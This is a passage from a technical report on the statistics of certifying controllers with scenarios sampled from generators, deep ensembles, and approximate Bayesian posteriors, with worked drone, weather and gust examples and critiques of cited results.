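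Holding the logs fixed is usually clearer. The engineer will use one generator, and real flights can provide evidence about how far its distribution is from P. The inequalities that convert a bound under Q into a bound under P also apply without change. Averaging over logs requires knowing how generators would vary across logs that nobody has collected. In either case, the engineer should not add a penalty for dependence to the distance between Q_θ and P, because that would count the missing downdraughts twice.

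Learning theorists have made the same choice. Shalizi's notebook *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009) describes an approach by Vladimir Pestov. An exchangeable sample stays within one i.i.d. component of the mixture, so Pestov requires accuracy only on that component.

The probability of failure on the next scenario also depends on where that scenario comes from. After a thousand passes, it is about 3 in 100 billion for another draw from the same generator, because the clean record makes it almost certain that this generator never produces downdraughts. It is 1% for a draw from a new generator trained on new logs, and 2% for a real day.

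### What exchangeability alone guarantees

Exchangeability does give one guarantee without any knowledge of θ. Take a fixed controller and N + 1 exchangeable scenarios, and let Aᵢ be the event that the controller fails scenario i and passes the other N. No two of these events can occur together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Exchangeability makes the probabilities equal, so each is at most 1/(N + 1). In particular,

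Pr(the first N pass and the next fails) ≤ 1/(N + 1).

For N = 1,000 this is just under 0.1%.

The result is much weaker than a scenario bound with 99.9% confidence. It limits the probability that a clean record and a failure both occur, but does little to limit the risk of failure once the clean record has occurred. For example, if someone shuffles 1,001 scenarios and the controller fails exactly one of them, the first thousand all pass with probability 1/1,001, and the last is then certain to fail.

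Let c be the probability that the next scenario fails, given that the first N passed. The inequality implies that if c exceeds ε, the probability that the first N all pass is below 1/((N + 1)ε). For this bound to equal β = 0.001 with N = 1,000, ε must be 0.999, compared with 0.0069 for independent draws. Reducing ε to 0.0069 at the same β would take about 145,000 exchangeable draws.

By de Finetti's theorem, the draws are i.i.d. given θ if the sampler could in principle run forever, which the shuffled pile can't. The full scenario bound then holds for Q_θ, but still not for the average over θ. In the drone example, that average is 1%, above the certified 0.69%, and a clean record occurs half the time.

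A similar result covers controllers designed from the scenarios. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) considers a procedure that discards r of the N scenarios and produces a design determined by at most ζ of the rest. The probability that a new scenario violates the design is at most (r + ζ)/(N + 1). The proof adds the new scenario to the list and repeats the procedure. If the procedure neither discards the new scenario nor needs it to determine the design, the design is the same as before and satisfies the new scenario. A violating scenario must therefore be one of the at most r + ζ scenarios that are discarded or determine the design, and by exchangeability each of the N + 1 scenarios is equally likely to be one of these.

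With ten determining scenarios, none discarded and N = 1,000, the limit is 1.0% on average over samples. Calafiore distinguishes this from a tail guarantee, which limits how often a sample leads to a bad design. An average of 1% could mean that one sample in a hundred leads to a design that always fails, while the rest lead to designs that never fail. Campi and Garatti's theorem rules this out for i.i.d. scenarios and a convex design with ten variables, because it limits the violation probability to 2.25% with 99.9% confidence.

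*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes the same distinction for conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to set the width of prediction intervals. Exchangeability guarantees the intervals' coverage on average, but it does not guarantee that the particular held-out sample will, with high probability, give good coverage, because the quantiles of an exchangeable sample need not converge to the true ones.

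### Draws that come in batches

The hidden factor may also change during a test. An engineer might generate scenarios in batches of m, with a new starting state or a newly trained generator for each batch. Suppose the batches are independent, and let ρ be the correlation between the pass-or-fail results of two draws in the same batch. If a single result has variance σ², the sum of N results has variance Nσ² from the draws themselves and N(m − 1)ρσ² from pairs within batches. The observed failure rate is then as precise as it would be with

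N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent draws. This is the effective sample size, and the denominator is the design effect. A thousand scenarios in 50 batches of 20, with ρ = 0.2, have a design effect of 4.8 and are worth about 208 independent draws. With ρ = 1 they are worth 50. In the downdraught example all the scenarios form a single batch with ρ of about 0.01. A thousand draws are worth about 90, and no number of draws is worth more than 99.

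The effective sample size cannot validly replace N in the scenario formula. The design effect describes the variance of an average, but the probability of a clean record depends on the whole distribution of the hidden factor, which ρ does not determine. Suppose a generator has a 0.08 probability of never exposing the failure and otherwise exposes it in 11% of draws. The average failure rate is 10.1%, ρ is again about 0.01, and a thousand draws have an effective sample size of 93. With N = 93, the scenario formula gives ε = 7.2% at a supposed 99.9% confidence, which implies that a generator with an average failure rate above 7.2% produces a clean record at most 0.1% of the time. This generator produces one 8% of the time, 80 times that limit.

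The engineer can get a valid bound by treating each batch as one test, provided all 50 batches are produced in the same way. The controller passes a test only if it passes all 20 scenarios in the batch. If it passes all 50 tests, then with 99.9% confidence, the probability that a new batch contains a failure is at most 12.9%. The same limit applies to the failure rate for a single draw, averaged over batches. Using the effective sample size of 208 would have given a bound of 3.3%.

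### A claim that dependence costs nothing

A thousand copies of one scenario are less informative than a thousand independent draws. For example, if one toss of a fair coin is copied a thousand times, the sample is all heads or all tails. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, is therefore wrong to claim that many standard guarantees, including the number of scenarios a design needs, hold unchanged for dependent data.

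Lauer's Theorem 1 concerns a quantity g computed from n draws, where changing draw i alone can change g by at most cᵢ. According to the theorem, g exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²). This is a known result for independent draws, but Lauer asserts it for any dependence. A counterexample is a single fair coin toss recorded 100 times, with g the share of heads. Changing one entry changes g by 0.01, so the theorem limits the probability that g exceeds 0.9 to exp(−32), or about 10^−14, but g equals 1 half the time.

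The proof tracks the expected value of g as the draws are revealed one at a time. It assumes that draw i can move this expectation only within a range of width cᵢ, whose end points depend only on earlier draws. But draw i may carry information about later draws, so the end points depend on it too. In the coin example, the first entry moves the expected share of heads from 1/2 to either 0 or 1.

Theorem 3 bounds the true error rate of every classifier in a family by its error rate on the sample plus a margin. For a family of two classifiers, "always heads" and "always tails", and a sample of 1,000, the theorem gives a margin of 0.19 at 95% confidence. If the sample is one toss of a fair coin copied 1,000 times, one of the classifiers makes no errors on it, however the coin lands. The bound then fails, because it puts that classifier's true error rate at 0.19 or less when the rate is 1/2.

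The mistake here is in a step that compares the record with an imaginary second sample of independent tosses. The proof swaps matching entries between the two samples at random and relies on the difference between their error rates keeping the same distribution. That holds for independent data, but when the record consists of copies of one toss, the error rate of either rule is 0 or 1 on the record and about 1/2 on the imaginary sample. The two rates therefore differ by about 1/2 before the random swaps and by close to zero after them. Swapping any single pair would be harmless, but the proof needs to swap many pairs independently, and the shared toss makes the pairs dependent.

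The same error undermines the claim about scenarios. For the simplest families of designs, Lauer's formula implies that 715 scenarios are enough to limit the violation probability to 10% with 99.9% confidence. Suppose the wind in a valley is equally likely to blow from the north or the south on any day, and a drone can have a cheap controller for one wind or an expensive controller for both. If the sampler returns 715 copies of one day's wind, the cheapest acceptable design is the controller for that wind alone, which fails on half of all days.

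The copy of the preprint in HAL, a French research archive, dates from 20 March 2023 and has no correction. Valid results for dependent data weaken the guarantee to account for the dependence. For example, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a penalty from the guaranteed coverage. It also assumes that dependence fades as draws get farther apart, which never happens when the draws are copies of a single draw.

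## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same architecture and training dataset, whose training differs only in the random initial weights and the random order of the data. Engineers usually average the networks' predictions and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. To get scenarios, an engineer keeps the networks separate. For the drone, an engineer could train ten networks on the same flight logs to predict how the drone will move, then have the verifier check the controller in each one.

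### The distribution that the seeds induce

Let D be the dataset, s the random numbers in one training run, and A the training recipe, which includes the architecture and any stopping rule. The run produces the network A(D, s). With D and A fixed, the network depends only on s, so runs with independent random numbers produce i.i.d. networks. Their common distribution is the sampling distribution Q. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, similarly define a deep ensemble as the average over all possible initialisations. They treat the few networks actually trained as a random sample for estimating that average.

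The scenario bound therefore applies, but it limits the probability that the controller fails in the next network trained this way, not in the real valley. If the flight logs contain no downdraughts, networks trained with new seeds are unlikely to produce them. Unless some networks reproduce the valley exactly, the total variation distance between Q and the target is 1, so the engineer would need a safety margin and some evidence of how much the networks differ from the real valley.

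Q depends heavily on the recipe in conditions that the logs do not cover. For example, the engineer might add copies of every flight record rotated by quarter turns. Gerken and Kessel prove that the distribution of very wide networks then treats those four directions alike, even for inputs far from the data. But the real valley may well have a prevailing wind in those conditions.

Some ensembles include several versions of a network saved during one training run. These versions share a history, so only separate runs count as independent draws. Discarding networks in which the controller does badly also invalidates the bound, because the remaining networks are no longer a random sample from Q.

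Networks trained the same way can differ more than their accuracy suggests. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits with different seeds, stopping each run at 99.4% test accuracy. For 100 test images per network, they tried to prove that no small change to the pixels would change the network's classification. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A controller that passes its tests in one world model could likewise fail in another that fits the flight logs equally well.

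### What five or ten networks can certify

If a controller is fixed in advance and passes in all N networks, the bound is again ε = 1 − β^(1/N). Ensembles are usually too small to give a useful ε at 99.9% confidence, so the table also gives ε at 95%.

| Networks, all passing | ε at 95% confidence | ε at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 29% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 16% |
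| 100 | 3.0% | 6.7% |

If the controller passes in all five networks of an ensemble, the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that it would pass in more than half of all networks trained this way. With ten networks and no failures, the upper limit on the fraction of networks in which it would fail is 26% at the same confidence, and a single failure raises that limit to 39%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 networks without a failure.

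Small ensembles are better at exposing common failures than at ruling out rare ones. Five networks have a 97% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in half of all networks, but only a 41% chance of revealing one that occurs in a tenth of them. The numbers in the table hold only if the engineer did not train the controller on the same networks.

### The exact distribution for very wide networks

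Q has an explicit formula for infinitely wide networks trained to minimise squared error. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses this result to examine whether the trained networks are samples from a posterior.

Before training, a network with random weights is a random function f₀. In the infinite-width limit, f₀ is a Gaussian process, meaning its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean is zero, and K(x, x′) denotes the covariance between f₀(x) and f₀(x′).

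A different function, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), governs training. It is the inner product of two gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights, one evaluated at x and the other at x′. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x. In the infinite-width limit, Θ is the same for every seed and stays constant during training.

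Let X be the training inputs and Y their target values, and define W(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹. The fully trained network is

f(x) = f₀(x) + W(x)(Y − f₀(X)).

Training adds a correction to the initial function, based on its errors on the data. Since f₀ is Gaussian and the formula is linear in f₀, the trained network is a Gaussian process too, with

mean W(x)Y

and covariance K(x, x′) − W(x)K(X, x′) − K(x, X)W(x′)ᵀ + W(x)K(X, X)W(x′)ᵀ.

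If the prior is a Gaussian process with covariance k and the data contain no noise, the Bayesian posterior has mean k(x, X)k(X, X)⁻¹Y and covariance k(x, x′) − k(x, X)k(X, X)⁻¹k(X, x′). Both formulas use only k, whereas the trained network involves two kernels, K for the initial function and Θ for the correction. These differ because K equals only the last layer's contribution to Θ. Unless one is a multiple of the other, the trained networks do not follow a Gaussian process posterior.

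A made-up example with one training input a and one new input b shows that the ensemble's distribution can differ from the posterior under either prior covariance, Θ or K. Let Θ(a, a) = Θ(b, b) = 2, Θ(a, b) = 1, K(a, a) = K(b, b) = 1 and K(a, b) = 0.8. Then W(b) = 0.5, and the trained networks' outputs at b have mean 0.5Y and variance 0.45. With prior covariance Θ, the posterior has the same mean but a variance of 1.5. With prior covariance K, the posterior has mean 0.8Y and variance 0.36.

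He and colleagues add the missing variance by giving each network an extra random function δ, which has covariance Θ − K and stays fixed during training. To construct δ, they draw a second set of initial weights, set those of the last layer to zero, and compute how fast the network's output changes as its own initial weights move in the direction given by this second set. The sum f₀ + δ has covariance Θ, the same function that governs training. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is an exact sample from the posterior with prior covariance Θ, and networks from separate runs are independent. In the made-up case, the variance at b rises from 0.45 to 1.5. He and colleagues prove that the modified ensemble's covariance is never smaller than the plain ensemble's.

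With this change, an engineer whose target P is a belief about the valley could have Q = P, but only if that belief starts from the prior with covariance Θ. The architecture and the scale of the initial weights determine that prior, so it doesn't reflect anything known about the valley.

The evidence from networks of ordinary size is mixed. In a one-dimensional problem with 20 training points in two clusters, the modified ensemble reproduced the variance of the exact posterior, while plain ensembles were too confident away from the data. In another test, He and colleagues trained ensembles on 700,000 flight-delay records from early 2008 and tested them on later ones. The modified ensembles did slightly worse when conditions had changed little, but better as conditions changed more. In a test with photographs, the modification did not clearly improve recognition of unfamiliar images. The theory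 covers only "lazy" training, in which a network behaves like a linear function of its weights near their starting values.

### Two Bayesian readings of the plain ensemble

Other researchers have argued that the unmodified ensemble is already Bayesian. According to *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025), Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensemble members are approximate posterior samples, because under the usual priors most of the posterior lies near the weights that fit the data best, and training finds such weights. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues consider this argument sensible but not rigorous.

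The members of a deep ensemble may represent separate peaks of the posterior. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether also covering the region around each peak improves predictions, using four datasets of images, text and molecules. They trained each model 30 times, formed ensembles of 2 to 20 networks, and used three methods to approximate the posterior around each network. Plain ensembles of ten or twenty networks mostly predicted better than ensembles with these approximations on data like the training data, but slightly worse on unfamiliar data. With only 30 networks to choose from, two random ensembles of 20 share about 13 members on average, so the repeated comparisons are far from independent.

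The approximations may be too crude to settle whether members resemble posterior samples. But good predictions are weak evidence that they do, since a step intended to bring the ensemble closer to the posterior often made its predictions worse. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) suggests this is because averaging helps when members make different errors, and posterior sampling doesn't aim for such differences. Anyone running a scenario test still needs to know which distribution the networks come from, however well their average predicts.

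Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue instead that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, with a prior chosen to make the observed data as probable as possible. Any prior that puts all its weight on best-fitting networks does this. These networks all give the data the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. A set of M best-fitting networks with equal weights is one such prior, so averaging their predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

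The proof is correct if every training run reaches the best possible fit, but the result is of little use for certification. If P consists of the M networks, a controller that passes in all of them has zero violation probability under P. This calculation involves no sampling and has no implications for network M + 1. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal in this sense and that one could call them too strong, because they make Bayesian updating trivial. For the scenario bound, the seed-induced distribution is the better choice of Q, and it exists whether or not it is given a Bayesian meaning.

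### Networks trained to differ

Separately trained networks may settle on much the same function, and then they add little to a test. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all the members together and push them apart. At each step, member i changes its weights wᵢ in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where p(wᵢ | D) is the posterior density, the gradients are with respect to wᵢ, and k is large when two members have similar weights. The first term moves the member towards a better fit, and the second moves it away from the others. Very different weights can produce the same function, so another version compares the members' outputs instead. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the members' distribution approaches the posterior as their number goes to infinity.

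The measured gains in diversity are modest. D'Angelo and Fortuin calculated the ratio of the members' disagreement on unfamiliar images to their disagreement on ordinary test images. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio was 6.39 for a plain ensemble and up to 6.95 for the versions that compare outputs, with slightly higher accuracy. For networks trained on small photographs, the ratio rose from 1.67 to at most 1.75, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.9%. The versions that compare weights were slightly more accurate than the plain ensemble on the photographs, but their ratios were no higher.

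Repulsion makes the members dependent, since each member's update uses the weights of all the others. Suppose half of all separately trained networks produce downdraughts. If two networks are trained independently, there is a 25% chance that neither produces them. Perfect repulsion would always yield one network that does and one that doesn't, and so expose the controller's failure. But it might also yield one of each if only 5% of separately trained networks produced downdraughts. In a small repulsive ensemble, the share of members in which the controller fails is therefore a poor estimate of any probability.

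The members of a repulsive ensemble are still exchangeable if their starting weights are i.i.d. and the update rule treats them all alike, but exchangeability alone gives only a weak guarantee. To get a confidence bound, the engineer has to train several repulsive ensembles separately and count each as one test, as with batches of scenarios. If all the networks pass, ten ensembles of five give ε = 26% at 95% confidence, while 50 separately trained networks would give 5.8%.

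### How often members share errors

Hauptvogel and Igel call the assumption of independent errors "idealized (and not realistic)". To measure how much errors overlap, they use the tandem loss, the probability that two networks are both wrong on the same input. If two networks are each wrong 10% of the time, their tandem loss is 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they always err together.

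*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the correlation between the errors of language models that judge other models' answers. For two judges trained from the same base model with different seeds, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If both judges had a 10% error rate, a correlation of 0.37 would mean that one judge is wrong on 43% of the items that the other gets wrong.

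The training runs in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) also began from a shared pretrained model. Three seeds had an average error rate of about 4%. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same item about once in 16,000 items. But all three missed the same 18 test items at every training-set size compared. Some of these items may have been mislabeled, in which case correct predictions would have been counted as errors.

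Ensemble members' errors can be correlated even without shared pretraining. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained 40 small networks from scratch, on data generated from known equations, to reproduce a formula used in simulating turbulent flow. One network had a typical error of 5.89 × 10⁻⁴, and the average of all 40 had an error of 4.59 × 10⁻⁴. If the networks' errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced the error to about 0.93 × 10⁻⁴. If the single network is typical, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between members' errors. Outside the training range, the ensemble's predictive distributions still gave the true values a higher likelihood than those of the three other methods tested.

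Models from different developers can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. When both models were wrong, 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than that, and one pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

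These correlations are consistent with separately trained members being i.i.d. draws from Q. The seeds are independent, but some inputs are hard for almost every network the recipe produces. These shared errors are part of the distance between Q and reality, and the bound for the next network still holds.

### Thousands of forecasts from 29 networks

Weather forecasting has produced some of the largest ensembles. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch on decades of reconstructed global weather, each with different random initial weights. They used 29 networks to represent uncertainty about how the atmosphere behaves. Each network predicts the weather six hours ahead, then takes its own output as the next input.

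To represent uncertainty about today's weather, Mahesh and colleagues also vary the starting state of the forecast. They add random noise to an earlier state of the atmosphere, run the network with and without it, rescale the difference between the two forecasts, and repeat. This produces a fast-growing disturbance, which they add to the current state for one forecast and subtract for another. With different seeds alone, the 29 networks' forecasts varied too little in the first days.

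In *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), Mahesh and colleagues made 128 disturbances for each of 29 networks and ran two forecasts per disturbance, which gave them 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023.

Suppose an engineer's plan for running a power grid passes when checked against all 7,424 forecasts for one day. The two forecasts from each disturbance start from mirror-image states, so each pair counts as one draw. If every disturbance begins with fresh noise, the 3,712 pairs are independent once the networks are fixed. Then, with 95% confidence, the probability that a new pair contains a failure, averaged over these 29 networks, is at most 0.08%. If all 7,424 forecasts were independent draws, ε would be 0.04% at the same confidence.

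Only 29 independent tests support a claim about a newly trained network, each consisting of one network and its 256 forecasts. The bound is therefore 9.8%, more than 200 times what it would be if all the forecasts were independent. Adding networks can lower the bound, but adding disturbances cannot. Training one network took 16 hours on 256 graphics processors, while producing all 7,424 forecasts for a day took 45 minutes on the same number. Training the 299 networks needed for ε = 1% would take about 1.2 million processor-hours.

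Mahesh and colleagues resampled 34 trained networks and found that the spread of forecasts levelled off at about 29 networks. They concluded that 29 networks adequately sample those their settings could produce. However, resampling cannot reveal a kind of network missing from all 34, and a kind that makes up 5% of training runs has a 17% chance of being missing. Average spread is also a poor measure of rare networks, which may be the ones in which a plan fails.

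The confidence intervals have a similar limitation, because Mahesh and colleagues computed them by resampling individual forecasts as if each came from a different network. For a hot day in Shreveport, Louisiana, a 58-member ensemble gave a 17% chance of extreme heat, with a 95% interval from 8.6% to 28%. The huge ensemble gave 18%, with an interval from 17.1% to 18.9%. If forecasts from the same network had a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect would make the huge ensemble's interval almost four times as wide when generalizing to all possible networks. Mahesh and colleagues do say that more members reduce only sampling uncertainty, not uncertainty about the model or the initial weather.

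At ten days, just over 1% of the recorded weather values were outliers, meaning that fewer than 95% of resampled ensembles had a range that included them. To avoid being an outlier, a value needs about three forecasts beyond it on each side. If the real weather had been exchangeable with the forecasts, only about 0.08% of values would have been outliers. For warm temperatures, in 0.32% of cases, all 7,424 forecasts were too cool although a conventional ensemble of 50 included the observed value. Mahesh and colleagues suggest that a bias in the huge ensemble's average may be responsible.

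## Approximate posteriors

Each network in a deep ensemble requires a full training run, so ensembles stay small. When the target P is a posterior, the engineer can instead fit a simple distribution to it once, then draw any number of world models from that distribution without further training.

If each draw uses fresh random numbers, samples from a fitted distribution Q are i.i.d., so the scenario bound holds for Q. The only uncertainty is how far Q is from the posterior.

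### Fitting once and drawing many times

Let θ stand for a world model's parameters and D for the data. The posterior density is p(D | θ)p(θ)/p(D). The numerator is easy to compute for any one θ, but p(D) is an integral over all possible parameter values. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains that this integral is intractable for a neural network.

Variational inference avoids the integral. The engineer chooses a family of convenient distributions, often Gaussians, and a computer searches for the member q closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

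KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ | D)],

where the average is over θ drawn from q. Substituting the formula for the posterior gives

KL(q‖prior) − E_q[log p(D | θ)] + log p(D).

The last term does not depend on q, so we can ignore it during training. But its value is unknown, so we can't tell from the training loss how small the divergence has become.

The Laplace approximation treats the weights of an ordinary trained network as the peak of the posterior, and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature there. Dropout sampling switches off random units both during training and afterwards, so that each random pattern gives a different model. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) describes dropout as variational inference with a family of distributions in which weights are randomly zero. It notes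 that the dropout rate, which the engineer usually sets by hand, determines how large a region of weights the draws explore.

In a scenario test, the engineer has to keep the same dropout pattern for a whole simulated flight. If the pattern changed at every time step, the models' errors would partly cancel, and the test would cover one noisy simulator instead of many sampled models.

### Why the fit tends to be too narrow

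The reverse KL divergence is the average, over the approximate posterior q, of log q minus the log of the true posterior. A region where q is close to zero adds almost nothing to this average, however probable the region is under the true posterior. But the difference of logarithms is very large wherever the true posterior is close to zero and q is not. Minimising the divergence therefore keeps q away from improbable parameters but does little to make it cover all the probable ones.

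Suppose the posterior p has two separate peaks, and the first contains a fraction w of the probability. If q has the same shape as the first peak and puts no probability on the second, then q = p/w on the first peak and the divergence is log(1/w), which is 0.69 for two equal peaks. If the peaks are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and lie 10 units apart, the best Gaussian centred between them has a divergence of about 3.3, so minimising the divergence fits the Gaussian to one peak. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2021) describes this as a bias towards avoiding false positives.

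If the ignored peak holds 2% of the probability, the divergence is only 0.02. That peak might contain all the models in which the valley has sudden downdraughts, and no draw from q would be one of them.

A known divergence would limit the total variation distance, by Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2).

Under Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 allows a distance of up to 0.1, which adds ten percentage points to the scenario bound, and a divergence of 2 or more allows any distance. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) cites reported divergences from about 1 to nearly 500, depending on the model and the variational family, and the inequality is of little use for values that large.

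### Two correlated parameters

Suppose the unknown parameters are the average gust strengths in two neighbouring zones of the valley. In suitable units, let their posterior be Gaussian with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Variational methods often use a factorised family, which treats all parameters as independent, because the number of quantities to fit then grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

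The diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix are both 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.26. For a factorised Gaussian with the right mean and variances v₁ and v₂, the reverse KL divergence is

½(5.26v₁ − log v₁ + 5.26v₂ − log v₂) + constant.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives v₁ = v₂ = 1/5.26 = 0.19, so the fitted standard deviation is 0.44 instead of 1. The value 0.19 is the variance one gust strength would have if the engineer knew the other exactly. *Beyond prediction* (2015) gives the same formula for any number of parameters and shows that the fitted variance never exceeds the true one. The two are equal only for a parameter uncorrelated with all the others.

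If the controller fails whenever the gust strength in the first zone exceeds 3, the probability of failure is 0.00135 (about 1 in 740) under the posterior but about 3 in 10^12 under the fit, where the threshold is 6.9 standard deviations from the mean. The chance of seeing at least one failure in a thousand draws is 74% for the posterior and about 3 in a billion for the fit. The density ratio dP/dQ is unbounded in the tails here and has infinite variance, so of the three transfer inequalities, only the total variation inequality still applies.

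The fit is too narrow in some directions and too wide in others, so multiplying the fitted standard deviations by a constant would not repair it. The table gives the probability of exceeding three true standard deviations for three kinds of failure.

| The controller fails if | Posterior | Reverse KL fit | Forward KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gusts are strong in the first zone | 1 in 740 | 3 in 10^12 | 1 in 740 |
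| the two gust strengths have a large sum | 1 in 740 | 1 in 10^21 | 1 in 56,000 |
| the first gust is much stronger than the second | 1 in 740 | 1 in 68 | 1 in 6 |

The last column comes from minimising the forward divergence KL(p‖q), which averages over the posterior. The resulting fit gives each parameter the correct standard deviation of 1 but still underestimates the risk of strong gusts in both zones. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove that when parameters are correlated, a factorised fit can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the variances, the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix.

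The Laplace approximation is exact for this posterior if it uses the full matrix of curvatures. For a network with a million weights, that matrix has 10^12 entries, so engineers often keep only the diagonal, which in this example again gives a variance of 0.19.

*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues that factorised fits do less harm in deep networks. A verifier runs the function that the weights define, and many different weight distributions can give similar functions. The paper shows that multiplying three matrices of independent weights can produce correlations between any two entries of the product. It also proves that a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers has some factorised distribution that reproduces the posterior's predictions at any input as closely as desired. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that minimising the reverse KL divergence will find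 this distribution. It also concerns predictions at one input at a time, whereas a simulated flight depends on the joint distribution of errors at hundreds of inputs.

Comparisons with slower methods suggest that the simple fits lose some accuracy. Balabanov and colleagues point out that a single dropout network samples only one peak of the posterior. On small image-recognition tasks, they found that several dropout networks trained separately came closer to a long Monte Carlo run than an ordinary deep ensemble did. They argue that training with dropout settles only in wide regions of weights, where the fit stays good under random changes, and that these regions represent the posterior better. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that recent Monte Carlo methods predicted better than both variational inference and the Laplace approximation on a network with 11 million parameters.

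### Posteriors for the parameters of a simulator

Sometimes the engineer already has a simulator but doesn't know its settings, such as the strength and frequency of gusts. Neural posterior estimation learns them from simulated examples. The engineer draws parameters θ from the prior, runs the simulator to get artificial flight data x, and repeats this thousands of times. The engineer then trains a network q(θ | x) to give high probability to the parameters that produced each dataset. Given the real flight data, the trained network supplies independent draws of θ.

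Maximising the average of log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, averaged over datasets. This divergence becomes infinite if q excludes parameters that the posterior allows, so q should be less likely to settle on one peak. The resulting posteriors are still often too narrow. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues tested this method and several alternatives in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021). They used seven problems, from a queue to the merger of black holes, and training sets of about 1,000 to 131,000 simulations. They checked how often regions that should contain the true parameters with a given probability, such as 95%, did so.

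Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, especially with few simulations, even though no problem had more than three parameters. Overfitting is a plausible reason, since a flexible network can improve its training score by placing too much probability near the parameters that generated each simulated dataset. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently widened the credible regions, but some remained too small.

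Such a shortfall is a lower bound on the total variation distance between q and the posterior, averaged over datasets. If the 95% regions contained the truth only 85% of the time, that average distance would be at least 0.10, and the scenario bound would need at least ten extra percentage points.

More real data makes the network's task harder because the true posterior becomes narrower. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (2024) shows that the number of simulations must grow faster than the number of real observations, at a rate that depends on the problem's dimension. Most applications use a few thousand simulations regardless.

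Recent results are better but still uneven. In *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), a neural posterior was well calibrated for three simulator parameters but overconfident about a fourth, which would be enough to hide any failure that depends on that parameter. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) reports almost perfect average coverage for the standard method on two of four test problems. A version trained to be conservative varied less between runs on those two problems but was still slightly overconfident in one test with a predator–prey model.

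*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) argues that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide over ones that are too narrow, because a narrow one can rule out a true hypothesis. The scenario bound gives another reason. If Q is a Gaussian with the right mean and a standard deviation 1.5 times too large, the density ratio of the posterior to Q never exceeds 1.5, and 1,000 scenarios without a violation still limit the violation probability under the posterior to 1.0%. If the standard deviation is even slightly too small, the ratio is unbounded. Extra width loosens the bound more when there are many parameters, though. For ten independent parameters, each with the same excess width, the ratio can reach 1.5^10, or about 58, and the bound rises to 40%.

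### Samplers that build theories in steps

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes using generative flow networks (GFlowNets) to sample whole explanatory theories, instead of parameter values, from a Bayesian posterior. An earlier paper, *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023), applies the idea to causal graphs, so that several competing graphs can contribute to each prediction.

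A GFlowNet builds an object x in steps, for instance a causal graph one arrow at a time. Its purpose is to produce each object with probability proportional to a positive score R(x). With R(x) = p(D | x)p(x), the result is the posterior, and the engineer again avoids computing p(D). One training rule, trajectory balance, requires that for every path τ leading to x,

Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x).

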